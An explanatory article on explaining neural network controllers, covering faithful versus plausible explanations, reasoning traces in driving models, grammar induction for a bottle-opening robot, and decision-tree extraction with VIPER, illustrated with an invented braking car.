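# Language explanations from neural network controllers, and whether they are faithful

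## What it means for a controller to explain itself

A neural network controller is a trained network that repeatedly reads a machine's sensors and sets its motors, brakes or valves. Engineers have built such controllers for cars, robots and data centre cooling. A language explanation of a controller is an account, in sentences or readable rules, of why the network chose an action. The two main ways to get one are to fit a readable description, such as a grammar or a list of rules, to the network's behaviour, and to train a model to write reasons in ordinary language. Either kind of account can read well and still be wrong about the network, and much of the research is about how to detect this.

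### The control loop

Åström and Murray (2006), in a textbook on feedback, describe control as a repeating cycle of sensing, computing and actuating. Sensors measure the machine's state, the controller compares it with the desired state and computes a correction, and actuators apply the correction. Control engineers call the function from sensor values to action the control law, while machine-learning researchers call it the policy. Here, "controller" means that function, and "operator" means the person who supervises the machine and can step in, who is usually not its developer.

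A thermostat's control law is short enough to serve as an approximate explanation of its behavior: the heater is on because the room is too cold. The explanation is not exact, even though the device has only one sensor and one switch. Åström and Murray point out that the heating plant and the sensor both lag, so a good thermostat turns the heater off slightly early, while the room is still below the set temperature.

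The control loop causes a second difficulty, because each action affects the readings that lead to later actions. A car brakes because the gap ahead is small, and the gap is small because the car did not brake a second earlier. An explanation has to stop tracing causes at some point, and it usually covers only a single step, saying why the controller took an action given its readings at that moment.

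Nobody writes down a neural controller's control law. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) uses the standard notation a_t ~ π(·|s_t). At step t, the policy π takes the state s_t, assigns probabilities to the possible actions, and draws the action a_t according to those probabilities. A step may last milliseconds for a robot and minutes for a building's climate system. Training determines π by adjusting the numbers inside the network, called weights, until its actions resemble an expert's or score highly on a measure of success.

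Suppose the network is tiny, with three sensor readings x, sixteen hidden units and one output. It computes h = max(0, W₁x + c₁) and brakes if w₂·h + c₂ is above zero. Its 81 weights (48 + 16 + 16 + 1) are a complete account of its behaviour, in the sense that anyone with a calculator can use them to work out what it will do for given readings. But no single weight represents "too close". Each reading feeds all sixteen units, the readings determine which units are active, and the effect of any one weight depends on the others. Networks that drive from camera images have millions or billions of weights.

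Access to a controller's internals is therefore not enough to explain its behaviour. In *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, Hayes and Shah (2017) point out that people who work beside robots may still learn nothing useful about a robot's behaviour from inspecting its control code, or may not find the part that concerns them, particularly when statistical methods encode the policy.

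### An invented example

A hypothetical car has a neural network that decides only whether to brake. It reads the gap d to the obstacle ahead (in metres), the closing speed v (in metres per second) and the brightness b of the camera image (from 0 to 1). To reduce the closing speed to zero within the gap, the car needs a constant deceleration of v²/(2d). The network brakes whenever this figure is over 3 m/s², which is sensible. It also brakes whenever b is under 0.2, whatever the gap, because of a quirk in its training data. For example, most of the dark images may have come from drives in which the human driver happened to be slowing down.

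| State | d (m) | v (m/s) | b | v²/(2d) (m/s²) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 10 | 0.8 | 1.00 | no braking |
| B | 20 | 10 | 0.8 | 2.50 | no braking |
| C | 15 | 10 | 0.7 | 3.33 | brake |
| D | 40 | 20 | 0.9 | 5.00 | brake |
| E | 80 | 20 | 0.9 | 2.50 | no braking |
| F | 60 | 20 | 0.6 | 3.33 | brake |
| G | 10 | 5 | 0.8 | 1.25 | no braking |
| H | 4 | 5 | 0.8 | 3.13 | brake |
| I | 50 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.00 | brake |
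| J | 30 | 15 | 0.7 | 3.75 | brake |

State I has the same gap and closing speed as state A and differs only in brightness. The reader knows why the car brakes in state I because the example includes the rule, but an operator would have only the weights and the car's behaviour.

### What operators ask

People were asking automation for reasons well before it contained neural networks. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, a report for NASA, Woods and Sarter (1998) collected questions that airline pilots asked about their cockpit systems, extending a list by the researcher Earl Wiener. These included what the system was doing now, why it did this, how the aircraft got into this mode and what would happen next. Engineers had designed the logic of these systems, but it still surprised crews. Woods and Sarter found that surprises were most likely when the automation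 acted without an immediately preceding command, the pilots didn't fully understand how it worked, and it gave weak feedback about what it was doing and would do next. Crews mostly discovered the problem from the aircraft's behavior, when it flew past the point where it should have begun descending or through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then they might have little time to recover, so an explanation that only comes afterwards has limited value to the person at the controls.

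Dulac-Arnold and colleagues list explainability as one of nine challenges in using learned controllers in real systems. In their account, owners and operators want reassurance about what a controller will do before it acts, particularly if it has found an unexpected way of doing its job, and they need to trace the source of an error after it happens.

Four questions cover most of what operators want. For the invented car they have exact answers:

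- When does it brake? Whenever stopping within the gap would take more than 3 m/s², and whenever the image is darker than 0.2. This answer covers every state at once.
- Why did it brake just now? In state C, because the gap was too short for the closing speed. In state I, because the image was dark.
- Why did it not brake in state B? Because the required deceleration was 2.5 m/s² and the image was bright. At the same speed it would have braked with a gap under 16.7 m, or with a brightness under 0.2.
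- What will it do next? From state B, if the closing speed holds at 10 m/s, it will brake in about a third of a second.

The "why not" form deserves particular attention. *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (Chen, Boggess and Feng, 2020) starts from social science research which holds that the best explanations are contrastive, meaning that they give the reason for one action instead of another. This fits the claim in a survey, *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021), that a person asks "why" when the robot's policy differs from the one they expect. An explanation can resolve the mismatch by correcting the person's expectation, or a change to the robot can make it behave as expected. An operator who learns that the invented car brakes for dark images will probably want the car changed.

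### Where an answer can come from

Some controllers contain a part that a person can read, and their explanations come directly from that part. *WHY* (2017) does this for a robot navigator. The robot's decisions come from a set of "Advisors", each with a one-line rationale, such as not going within a set distance of an obstacle, or getting close to the target. When someone asks about an action, the program looks up which Advisors were responsible for it and puts their rationales and comments into sentence templates. The words and the action have the same origin, so the link between them is very strong. However, the explanation covers only the readable part. If a neural network had told the Advisors where the obstacles were, the explanation would not include how the network located them. Some parts also look readable but aren't. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and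 Goldberg (2020) warn that a claim that something is "inherently interpretable" needs to be verified like any other. Their example is attention, a set of numbers inside many language models that researchers had read as showing which words mattered, until later studies cast doubt on that reading.

Where the network has no readable part, an analyst can fit a surrogate to it afterwards. A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the network's choices: a decision tree, a short program, or a grammar, meaning a finite set of rules for which sequences of actions are allowed and how they are built from parts. The usual score is fidelity, the share of tested situations in which surrogate and network choose the same action. "Brake when v²/(2d) is over 3" has a fidelity of nine in ten on the table above. Drop state I, as a test drive in daylight would, and it scores a perfect nine in nine. Jacovi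 and Goldberg trace the appeal of fidelity to an assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The daylight test is a small counterexample, since the rule ignores brightness and the network does not. (If the developers let the surrogate drive the car in the network's place, the problem goes away, because the surrogate is then the controller.)

A separate model can also narrate, taking in the scene and the action and writing a sentence like those people wrote in its training examples. Jacovi and Goldberg single out this arrangement as one in which plausibility dominates and nothing guarantees faithfulness. In state I, for example, people who watch a car brake with something 50 m ahead of it tend to write that it slowed for the thing ahead. A narrator trained on their sentences will write that too, and nothing in its training penalises it for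 missing the brightness.

Finally, the text can come from the controller itself. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are networks that take in images and text and put out actions, often with a passage of text in between, called the reasoning trace. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) describes driving traces that may be one sentence, a long chain of steps or a series of questions and answers about the scene. Whether a trace should be believed as the controller's own account depends on how the system connects it to the action. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 130 methods for driving, notes that a trace can look like reasoning even when a separate planner or output module produced the action. In that case, there is no more reason to believe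 the trace than to believe a narrator's sentence.

### Faithful, plausible and functional

Writing about systems that process language, Jacovi and Goldberg distinguished two properties that many earlier papers had conflated. An explanation is plausible if a person finds it convincing, and faithful if it reflects what actually produced the output. The distinction applies unchanged to controllers.

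For a faithful explanation in driving, consider a case from Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*. A fallen tree blocks the lane. The car changes lanes, and its trace gives as reasons that the neighbouring lane is clear and that the line between the lanes is dashed. If the trace is faithful, these facts and the tree determined the manoeuvre, and with the tree gone the same car would drive straight on. (The paper also has a formal version, in which the action may depend on the scene only by way of the text.)

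An unfaithful explanation can be as plausible as a faithful one. Manalu and colleagues give the example "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down". A passenger would accept this, but the network may have slowed only because cars in its training data usually slowed at that kind of junction, in which case it would have slowed for an empty crossing too. The explanation also names the manoeuvre that the car performs. This agreement, called reasoning-action consistency, is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

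Manalu and colleagues call the pedestrian sentence a "double promise" that the stated reason contributed to the manoeuvre and that the pedestrian is a relevant cause of the slowing. One promise can hold when the other fails. Suppose the invented car wrote a sentence before acting, and in state I the dark image led it to write "the car ahead is too close", which led it to brake. If deleting the sentence stops the braking, the first promise holds. The second still fails, because the gap was 50 m and the darkness caused the braking.

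Jacovi and Goldberg argue against asking people to judge whether explanations are faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. That is a little too strong, since a developer who deliberately plants a quirk in a network knows the correct explanation for it. For quirks nobody planted, the argument seems correct, and human ratings then measure only plausibility. Mistaking plausibility for faithfulness can do serious harm. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who reads a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing account of the model's reasons, and believes the account. A plausible but unfaithful account may be the worst case there, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

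The third term is "functional", which Foutter and colleagues use for reasoning that improves what the controller does, whether or not it reflects how the controller chose the action. Suppose a car plans better paths when its network first writes a sentence about the scene, and plans equally good ones when an experimenter swaps in a sentence about a different street. Writing the sentence helps, perhaps because it gives the network more computation before it chooses a path. The text is therefore functional, but it is unfaithful because the improvement doesn't depend on what it says.

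Better driving is therefore weak evidence that a controller's stated reasons are truer. A check by Foutter and colleagues on Alpamayo, a family of driving VLAs, also suggests this. They compared a version trained on annotated demonstrations with one trained further by reward. For 200 samples, an annotator judged whether the two versions' texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then recorded which version planned the path closer to an expert's, measured by average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between corresponding points of two paths. The further-trained version's path improved most reliably where its text was also better, but it also improved in cases where neither text fitted the scene and in cases where the annotator preferred the earlier version's text. The researchers call the link between better text and better driving weak and inconclusive,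 which is fair for 200 samples. Besides, the annotator was judging whether the text fitted the scene, not whether it produced the path.

An explanation can be useful without being faithful everywhere. It simplifies the network, so it will be wrong somewhere, and Jacovi and Goldberg would rather ask how faithful a method is, and for which inputs, than look for a counterexample that disproves it. On that view, "it brakes because the gap is too short for the speed" is a good explanation of the invented car in five of the six states where it brakes. An operator who runs the car only in daylight could rely on it, provided someone has found out where it stops being true.

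## Learning a grammar of the controller's actions

The braking rule for the invented car describes one decision at a time. A robot that opens a jar performs a series of actions, and the reason for each action is often its place in the series. For example, the robot twists the lid because it has just pressed it down. A grammar can capture such reasons. Its words are action primitives, short movements such as "grasp" or "twist" that designers treat as units, and its sentences are the sequences of actions that complete a task. Parsing a sequence means working out which rules of the grammar produce it. If the sequence is unfinished, the parse shows which step the robot has reached and which actions can follow. This mostly answers what the robot will do next and partly answers why it acted as it did.

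### A small grammar, built by hand

Suppose a robot has opened three bottles with these actions:

1. grasp, twist, pull
2. grasp, push, twist, pull
3. grasp, push, twist, push, twist, pull

Every sequence starts with "grasp" and ends with "pull". In between, the robot turns the cap once or twice, and each turn is either a plain twist or a push and then a twist. Three rules cover this:

- Task → grasp Turns pull
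- Turns → Turn | Turn Turns
- Turn → twist | push twist

The arrow means "consists of" and the bar means "or". Capitalised names stand for parts of the task, and lower-case words are actions. Because Turns appears in its own rule, the grammar allows any number of turns of the cap.

Counting gives each option a probability. The sequences contain four turns, and three of them include a push, so "push twist" gets 3/4 and "twist" gets 1/4. After a turn, the robot made another turn once and went on to pull three times, which gives 1/4 and 3/4. With these numbers attached, the rules form a stochastic context-free grammar. ("Context-free" means that a rule applies to its part of the task wherever that part occurs, whatever comes before or after it.)

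Suppose the robot has done grasp, push, twist. The parse shows one complete turn. The next action is "pull" with probability 0.75, "push" with probability 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.19 or "twist" with probability 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 0.06, and it cannot be "grasp". If the robot had done only grasp, push, the next action would have to be "twist", since a push occurs only as the first half of a turn.

The rules also allow sequences that the robot never performed, such as grasp, twist, push, twist, pull, which has a probability of about 0.035. Three examples are too few to tell whether this sequence is another good way to open a bottle or an accident of how the rules group the actions.

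A plain list of the three sequences, with probability 1/3 each, would actually fit the data better. It gives them a joint probability of 1/27, or 0.037, against 0.011 for the rules above. To stop lists from always winning, methods for learning grammars (grammar induction) penalise size. Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *A tale of two explanations*, whose bottle-opening robot is the fullest example of the approach, look for a grammar G with a high value of

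p(G | X) ∝ e^(−α‖G‖) × p(x₁ | G) × p(x₂ | G) × …

Here X is the set of demonstrated sequences x₁, x₂, …, ‖G‖ is the size of the grammar, and the constant α sets how heavily size counts against it. If size is the number of symbols to the right of the arrows, the list has size 13 and the rules have size 9, and the rules score higher once α is above about 0.3. A grammar that allows the four actions in any order needs only 7 symbols, but it gives the three sequences a joint probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹, so it scores higher than the rules only if α is above about 10. An induced grammar therefore depends partly on a constant that its designers chose and that an operator could not guess from reading the rules.

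Researchers often draw such a grammar as an And-Or graph. An And-node, like Task above, is a part whose components must all occur. An Or-node, like Turn, is a choice with a probability on each branch. The actions are the end points. In a temporal And-Or graph, the components of an And-node occur in order. A parse includes one branch of every Or-node it reaches.

### A robot that opens medicine bottles

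Child-safety caps make a good test because pushing a cap down while twisting it looks much like just twisting it. Edmonds and colleagues therefore recorded people opening bottles while wearing a glove with 26 force sensors, plus motion sensors for finger position. They collected 64 demonstrations: 29 on a bottle with an ordinary cap, 23 on one with a push-and-twist lock and 12 on one with a pinch-and-twist lock.

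People divided each recording into actions and labelled them, which turned the 64 demonstrations into 64 sentences. The induction algorithm then built a temporal And-Or graph from small fragments, greedily adding the ones that helped explain the sentences. The final graph covers all three bottles, with Or-nodes where the ways of opening them differ.

To choose an action from the grammar alone, the robot uses prefix probabilities. The prefix probability of a series of actions is the total probability of all sentences that begin with it. Dividing two of these gives the probability of the next action:

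p(next action | actions so far, G) = p(actions so far + next action | G) / p(actions so far | G)

In the hand-built grammar, for example, the prefix "grasp, push, twist" has probability 0.75, and adding "pull" lowers it to 0.5625. The probability that "pull" comes next is therefore 0.5625 / 0.75, or 0.75. An Earley parser, a standard algorithm from computational linguistics, computes such values without listing every sentence. The robot samples its next action from these probabilities, because always taking the most likely one would make it too rigid.

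The grammar has no access to the force sensors, so it would carry on with its sentence whether or not the cap had moved. A neural network, which Edmonds and colleagues call the haptic model ("haptic" means to do with touch), supplies this information. It has three parts:

- An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and rebuild it, reduces the 80 numbers from the human hand (26 forces and 54 for its pose) to a code of eight.
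- A mapping network translates the robot's four numbers, the gripper's position and the force on it in three directions, into the same eight-number code. It learns from pairs of recordings in which the robot and a person have just completed the same action.
- A classifier takes the code and the current action, and outputs a probability for each possible next action, as learned from what people did next.

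Unlike the grammar, this network can't keep track of a long procedure, because its only inputs are the current forces and the current action.

A generalized Earley parser combines the two by looking for the action sequence with the highest probability under the grammar and the network together. Edmonds and colleagues adapted it from an algorithm for labelling recorded video, in which every past action is uncertain. A robot knows what it has already done, so they fix the past actions as certain, and only the next one remains open. The calculation is then close to a simple product. Take the hand-built grammar after grasp, push, twist, and suppose the cap still resists, so that an invented network favours another push:

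| Next action | Grammar | Network | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| pull | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| push | 0.1875 | 0.6 | 0.1125 |
| twist | 0.0625 | 0.1 | 0.00625 |
| grasp | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The robot pushes, although pulling was more probable under the grammar alone. It cannot grasp, whatever the network's output, because the grammar gives "grasp" a probability of zero at this point. Edmonds and colleagues give a similar example in which the grammar assigns 0.60 to pushing and 0.40 to pinching. With the network's output included, the values become 0.060 for pushing and 0.119 for pinching. At the start there is no force reading, so the parser gives every action the same network probability and the choice depends only on the grammar.

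### How often it opened the bottle

The robot tried each planner 31 times on each of five bottles. Three bottles came from the demonstrations, and two were new ones that gave the gripper different tactile feedback. The combined planner did best on all five. Across the bottles, its advantage was statistically significant over the grammar alone (P = 0.0015) and over the network alone (P < 0.001), while the grammar and the network did not differ significantly (P = 0.72). The grammar did slightly better than the network on the ordinary cap but worse on the pinch-and-twist lock. It did about as well on the new bottles as on the equivalent familiar ones, whereas the network's performance dropped significantly.

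Results from an earlier version of the robot show roughly how large these effects are. In 2017, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues ran about 60 attempts per bottle for *Feeling the Force*, divided among the three ways of planning. The table counts every run that opened the bottle, including those with an extra or wrong action.

| Bottle | Grammar only | Network only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cap, demonstrated | 65% | 22% | 78% |
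| Push-and-twist, demonstrated | 39% | 35% | 83% |
| Pinch-and-twist, demonstrated | 11% | 12% | 35% |
| Push-and-twist, new | 57% | 43% | 93% |
| Push-and-twist at least twice, new | 30% | 17% | 61% |

On the push-and-twist bottle used in the human demonstrations, the combined planner opened the bottle with at least one extra or wrong action in 65% of runs and reproduced one of the human sequences exactly in 17%.

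The poor result on the pinch-and-twist bottle shows how a readable part can help diagnose failures. Before the gripper touches the cap, the robot has no information about which lock it faces, so it relies on the grammar to choose its first move. Pinching was rare in the demonstrations, so the grammar gives it a probability of only about 15% at that point. When the robot did start with a pinch, it completed the task every time. The team could trace most of the failures on this bottle to the probability on one branch of the grammar, and it's hard to imagine anyone doing the same with the weights of the haptic network.

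### What people made of its explanations

In the 2019 work, Edmonds and colleagues also tested whether displays of the robot's planning helped people. They recruited 163 psychology students and excluded 13 who failed a check on whether they understood the force display, which left 150 in five groups. Each person watched two videos of the robot with the same bottle, one in which it succeeded and one in which it failed. What appeared beside the videos depended on the group:

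- The baseline group saw nothing extra.
- The symbolic group saw the grammar planner's choice of action at each step, as the robot made it.
- The haptic group saw a live picture of the gripper, coloured from green for no force to red for a large one.
- The combined group saw the symbolic and haptic displays together.
- The text group saw a written summary at the end of the video, saying why the robot had succeeded or failed. One summary said that the key actions were pushing the cap three times and twisting it three times.

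Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how far they trusted or believed that the robot had the ability to open a medicine bottle. After that they watched a new, successful run without any display. The video stopped after each action, and they picked the robot's next action from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Edmonds and colleagues report these means, with standard deviations in brackets:

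| Group | Trust rating | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 71.7 (16.8) | 48.1% (17.6) |
| Symbolic | 81.9 (17.4) | 64.1% (22.8) |
| Haptic | 75.7 (16.2) | 54.1% (23.1) |
| Combined | 82.6 (17.5) | 64.4% (20.2) |
| Text | 70.1 (22.7) | 59.3% (21.8) |

People trusted the robot more when they saw its decisions displayed in real time than when they read a written summary. The symbolic and combined groups' trust ratings were about 12 points above the text group's and 10 or 11 above those of the baseline group, which received no explanation. All four differences were significant at the 5% level. The text group trusted the robot no more than the baseline group did. The force display alone did not raise trust significantly, and adding it to the symbolic display made almost no difference to either measure. Yet the robot needed its sense of touch to open the harder bottles, so the component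 people found most convincing was not the one that mattered most for those bottles.

The prediction results are less favourable to the displays. The symbolic and combined groups predicted better than the baseline group, but so did the text group. The gap of about five points between the live displays and the text was not significant. People apparently learned something about the robot from reading the summary, but it did not make them trust the robot more.

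There are two reasons to be careful with the trust result. First, with five groups, each measure has ten pairwise comparisons, and the Bonferroni correction would require P values below 0.005. The symbolic and combined groups would still predict significantly better than the baseline group (P = 0.004 and 0.002), but none of the differences in trust would be significant (P = 0.019 to 0.030). Second, the summary differed from the other explanations in several ways at once: it came after the action, had less detail and was in words, which the researchers wrote from the robot's action plan. The fairest reading is probably that an explanation during the action works better than one afterwards, which fits the experience of the airline crews who discovered too late what their automation was doing. The study can't show whether words are worse than diagrams, because no group saw a sentence at each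 step.

A higher rating also isn't necessarily more accurate. All the participants had seen the same robot succeed once and fail once, and a display that raises confidence on the same evidence could make an operator slower to step in. No group saw a false display, such as the plan from a different run, so the experiment can't show whether it mattered to participants that the displayed plan was the real one.

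### Whose behaviour the grammar describes

The symbolic display was at least partly faithful, because the grammar's probabilities are one of the two factors in the product and so influence the robot's choice. For any given action, one could state how much the grammar and the network each contributed, but the network's contribution stays unexplained. In the invented table above, an operator could learn that the robot pushed because the force readings outweighed the grammar's preference for pulling, but not why those readings favoured a push. The coloured gripper doesn't explain this, because it shows the network's input but not how the network uses it.

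The grammar cannot fill the gap because it was learned from human demonstrations, so it describes how people open medicine bottles. Retraining the haptic network could change its behaviour completely without changing the grammar. To describe a controller, a grammar has to be learned from that controller's actions.

Christodoulou, Lange and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Structured Hierarchical Grammar Representations of Actions*, infer one that way. Reinforcement learning trains a controller (an "agent") by trial and error, with rewards for success. The researchers pause the training, take the actions from the agent's best episodes without random exploration, and run a grammar algorithm on them. The simplest one they describe is Sequitur, which replaces repeated sub-sequences with new symbols. Their example is the puzzle Towers of Hanoi, with the letters a to f for the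 six possible moves. Suppose the agent has played

bafbcdbafecfbafbcdbcfecdbafbcdb

Sequitur finds four repeated pieces: G = bc, H = ec, I = baf and J = bafbcd. J consists of I, then G, then d, so the pieces form a hierarchy. The 31 moves shrink to the 11 symbols J I H f J G f H d J b. To avoid creating symbols for chance repetitions, the version used in the experiments adds a symbol only if it reduces the total information needed to write down the sequence. This has much the same effect as the size penalty in the bottle grammar.

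The researchers mainly wanted the agent to learn faster, and explanation was a side benefit. The agent receives the new symbols as macro-actions, which are sequences of actions it can select in a single choice. This improved the scores of one standard learning algorithm in all 8 Atari games they tried, with a median gain of 31%, and of another in 19 of 20 games, with a median gain of 96%. The grammar doesn't account for all of the improvement, because in the game Qbert the advantage disappeared when the researchers removed a technique that stores each experience a second time, relabelled with a macro-action or with its component moves.

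Christodoulou and colleagues say that their method makes the agent interpretable by extracting its most common subroutines, or macro-actions. The claim is reasonable for some of these. In Beam Rider, a game about shooting enemies and avoiding their fire, one macro-action is to move down and right four times, shoot four times, and then do both again. Others were more than 100 moves long, and few people would understand the agent better by reading them. The agents also often abandoned a macro-action partway, when a different move had a sufficiently higher estimated value. The macro-actions they started averaged 20.0 moves, but they carried out only 6.9 on average. An operator who used the grammar to predict the rest of a sequence would often be wrong.

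A Sequitur grammar also differs from an And-Or graph in having no Or-nodes. It reproduces only the sequence it was built from, so it summarises what the agent did on one occasion and does not show which sequences the agent might produce.

### Missing conditions and missing words

Even a grammar of the controller's own actions leaves out what the controller sensed. For the invented car, the only words would be "brake" and "no braking". The grammar could record that braking comes in runs of a certain length, but its rules could not include the gap or the brightness, because neither is an action. At an Or-node, the grammar gives the probability of each branch, but an operator who asks "why" usually wants to know what decided the branch this time. As a possible remedy, *Feeling the Force* mentions attaching attributes, such as the type of bottle, to the nodes so that the probabilities depend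 on the situation.

The grammar is also limited by its vocabulary of actions. Edmonds and colleagues designed the robot's primitives by hand and assumed that every human action had a robot equivalent. They note that a grammar can arrange its actions in new orders but cannot discover new ones. The labels also hide differences within an action. A person may have to twist a lid twice where a gripper that rotates further needs only one twist, but each of these movements is labeled "twist".

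Bottle opening has natural breaks between actions, but a car's steering angle changes continuously, so it isn't obvious where "keeping the lane" ends and "starting to overtake" begins. Someone has to choose the boundaries before induction can start, and different boundaries would lead to a different grammar.

Few papers from 2025 and 2026 appear to induce grammars in this strict sense for controllers. The closest recent method, from *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (Pan, Luo and colleagues, 2026), learns a state machine, and it does address the problem of words. It starts from unlabelled recordings of a robot's camera images, joint positions and actions. A network encodes each observation, and a clustering algorithm groups similar ones without a preset number of groups. Each group becomes a symbol. A second algorithm then merges histories into a single state when similar behaviour follows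 them. In the resulting machine, the current state and symbol together set the probabilities of the next state and of a rough action. For a task in which the robot inserts an object, the machine represents retrying as a return to an earlier state after a failed insertion.

A state machine is less expressive than a context-free grammar because it can't represent nesting to unlimited depth, such as opening any number of boxes inside one another and closing them in reverse order. Many robot tasks don't require such nesting, and a state machine could express the hand-built bottle grammar exactly. A state machine also has an advantage over a grammar of actions alone, because its transitions depend on what the robot observes.

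Pan and colleagues can run the method on recordings of a trained controller, using that controller's own encoder, so that the machine describes the controller rather than a human demonstrator. The machine still falls short of a faithful account in words in two ways. First, a language model, GPT, generates names such as "Hold" from typical members of each group, so the names are guesses at what the members have in common. Second, the machine provides only the rough action, and a separate neural network adds a correction that no state name covers. The team reports that a policy built this way from a pre-trained vision-language-action model outperformed the original on CALVIN, a benchmark of robot manipulation tasks, with 39% fewer parameters. The improvement means that the new policy sometimes acts differently from the original network, so it can't be an exact description of that network.

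Other recent work on explaining controllers ignores sequences and relates what the controller senses to what it does. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) learns logical rules from pairs of states and actions in an agent's recorded behaviour. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) fits a decision tree to the same kind of record, then uses a language model to turn the tree into sentences. These rules and trees can mention the gap and the brightness, but they cannot represent the order of steps in a task unless the state includes the history.

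## Extracting rules, programs and state machines from a trained network

Engineers were building controllers from verbal rules before anyone tried to extract such rules from neural networks. In 1975 Ebrahim Mamdani and Sedrak Assilian ran a small laboratory steam engine on rules of the kind "if the level is high, close the valve a little". Their method, fuzzy control, treats "high" as a matter of degree. Suppose a designer decides that a tank level of 70 cm is "high" to degree 0.6 and "normal" to degree 0.4. One rule closes the valve by 10% when the level is high, and another leaves it alone when the level is normal. A simple way to combine them is a weighted average, which closes the valve by 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 0% = 6%. The rules, the definitions of the words and the way of combining them make up the whole controller, so an explanation that states them is automatically faithful.

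A surrogate fitted to a trained network offers no such guarantee, so an engineer has to find out how closely it matches the network.

### What a fidelity score can miss

For the invented car, the rule "brake if the gap is under 20 m" agrees with the network in states A, B, C, E and H. It fails to brake in D, F and J, where the car is closing fast, and in I, where it is dark. It also brakes needlessly in G, where the car is slow. Its fidelity is therefore five in ten, lower than the six in ten that the rule "always brake" would score.

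A fidelity figure should therefore be compared with a baseline, the score of a rule that always picks the most common action. This baseline can be very high. *ReShap* (2026) measures how often trees and regressions choose the same action as game-playing networks. It leaves out one result each for MsPacman and RoadRunner because the recorded play contained fewer than two distinct actions. A surrogate that ignores its inputs could score 100% on such a recording.

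The earlier rule, "brake if v²/(2d) is over 3", scored nine in ten because it misses only state I. If one state in a thousand were dark instead of one in ten, the same rule would score 99.9% and still be just as wrong about dark states. The average score obscures the cause that an operator most needs to know about, and more so the rarer that cause is. Scoring bright and dark states separately would reveal the problem, but someone would first have to suspect that lighting matters.

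Even a perfect score can come from a wrong rule. CART, a standard algorithm for fitting decision trees, repeatedly picks the threshold on a single input that best separates the actions. Given d, v and b for the ten states, it can produce this tree:

- If b is under 0.75, brake.
- Otherwise, if d is under 7 m, brake.
- Otherwise, if v is over 15 m/s and d is under 60 m, brake.
- Otherwise, do not brake.

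The tree matches the network in all ten states. It tests brightness first because the network happened to brake in the four dimmest states, C, F, I and J, although in three of them it braked because of the gap. But with a gap of 100 m, a closing speed of 10 m/s and a brightness of 0.7, the tree brakes and the network does not.

If the engineer supplies v²/(2d) as a fourth input, CART finds a much better tree from the same ten states: brake if v²/(2d) is over about 2.8 or b is under 0.45. The choice of inputs limits a tree much as the choice of action primitives limits a grammar. The engineer still needs more states to move the 0.45 threshold down to its true value of 0.2.

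### Decision trees from fresh queries

The engineer can easily collect more states, because the network will give an action for any input. Choosing which inputs to try is harder. If the engineer records only the network's own driving, the surrogate doesn't learn what to do after it makes a mistake, because the network seldom gets into the situations those mistakes lead to.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, a widely used method for fitting trees. It builds on an earlier imitation algorithm, DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), and works as follows:

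1. The network controls the system for several runs, and the program records each state with the network's action.
2. CART fits a tree to the records.
3. The tree controls the system for several runs. The program records the states that the tree reaches and labels each with the action that the network would have taken there.
4. The program adds these to the earlier records, fits a new tree and returns to step 3.
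5. After a set number of rounds, it keeps the tree that performs best in a final comparison.

The ten-state tree above would brake on a dull afternoon with a clear road ahead. The network would label those states "no braking", and the next tree would have a lower brightness threshold. But the loop only visits states that occur while the tree is driving, so if all the runs take place in daylight, it never visits state I.

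VIPER also gives more weight to states where the choice of action matters. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward to expect if the controller takes action a in state s and the network makes every later decision. Let V(s) be the same quantity for the network's own choice of action. Each state then has the weight

V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a)

and VIPER draws its training examples in proportion to these weights. Suppose that in state H braking is worth 100 and not braking, which causes a crash, is worth 0. The weight is 100. In state A, driving on is worth 99 and braking 97, so the weight is 2, and CART sees state H fifty times as often as state A.

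Bastani and colleagues justify the weights with an artificial example that amounts to a corridor. A large prize lies through a side exit near the left end, and a slightly smaller one lies at the right end. The network starts in the middle, walks left and takes the exit. A copy that always goes left agrees with the network everywhere except at the exit, where it walks past the prize and earns nothing. A copy that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere but earns nearly as much as the network. The first copy scores higher on plain agreement, while the second scores higher on VIPER's measure. The second is clearly the better replacement controller, but "it goes left" is the better description of the network.

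The same tension affects the invented car. In state I the network brakes for no good reason, so suppose braking there is worth 97 and driving on 99. The network's own action is now the worst one available, V(s) equals the minimum, and the weight is zero. VIPER would never train on the state that reveals the quirk. (In practice it uses the network's own estimates of these values. A network that wrongly rates braking as the better choice would give state I a small weight instead of none.)

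The weights make trees much smaller. On the Atari game Pong, VIPER ran for 80 rounds of ten games and produced a tree of 769 nodes that achieved the maximum score of 21. Unweighted DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. On cart-pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, a tree with one question and two answers achieved a perfect score.

Few people could read 769 nodes as an explanation, however. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the conditions that led a VIPER tree to an action can always be listed, but a person can't work through the computation of a deep tree themselves. VIPER's trees are also larger than their performance requires, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023).

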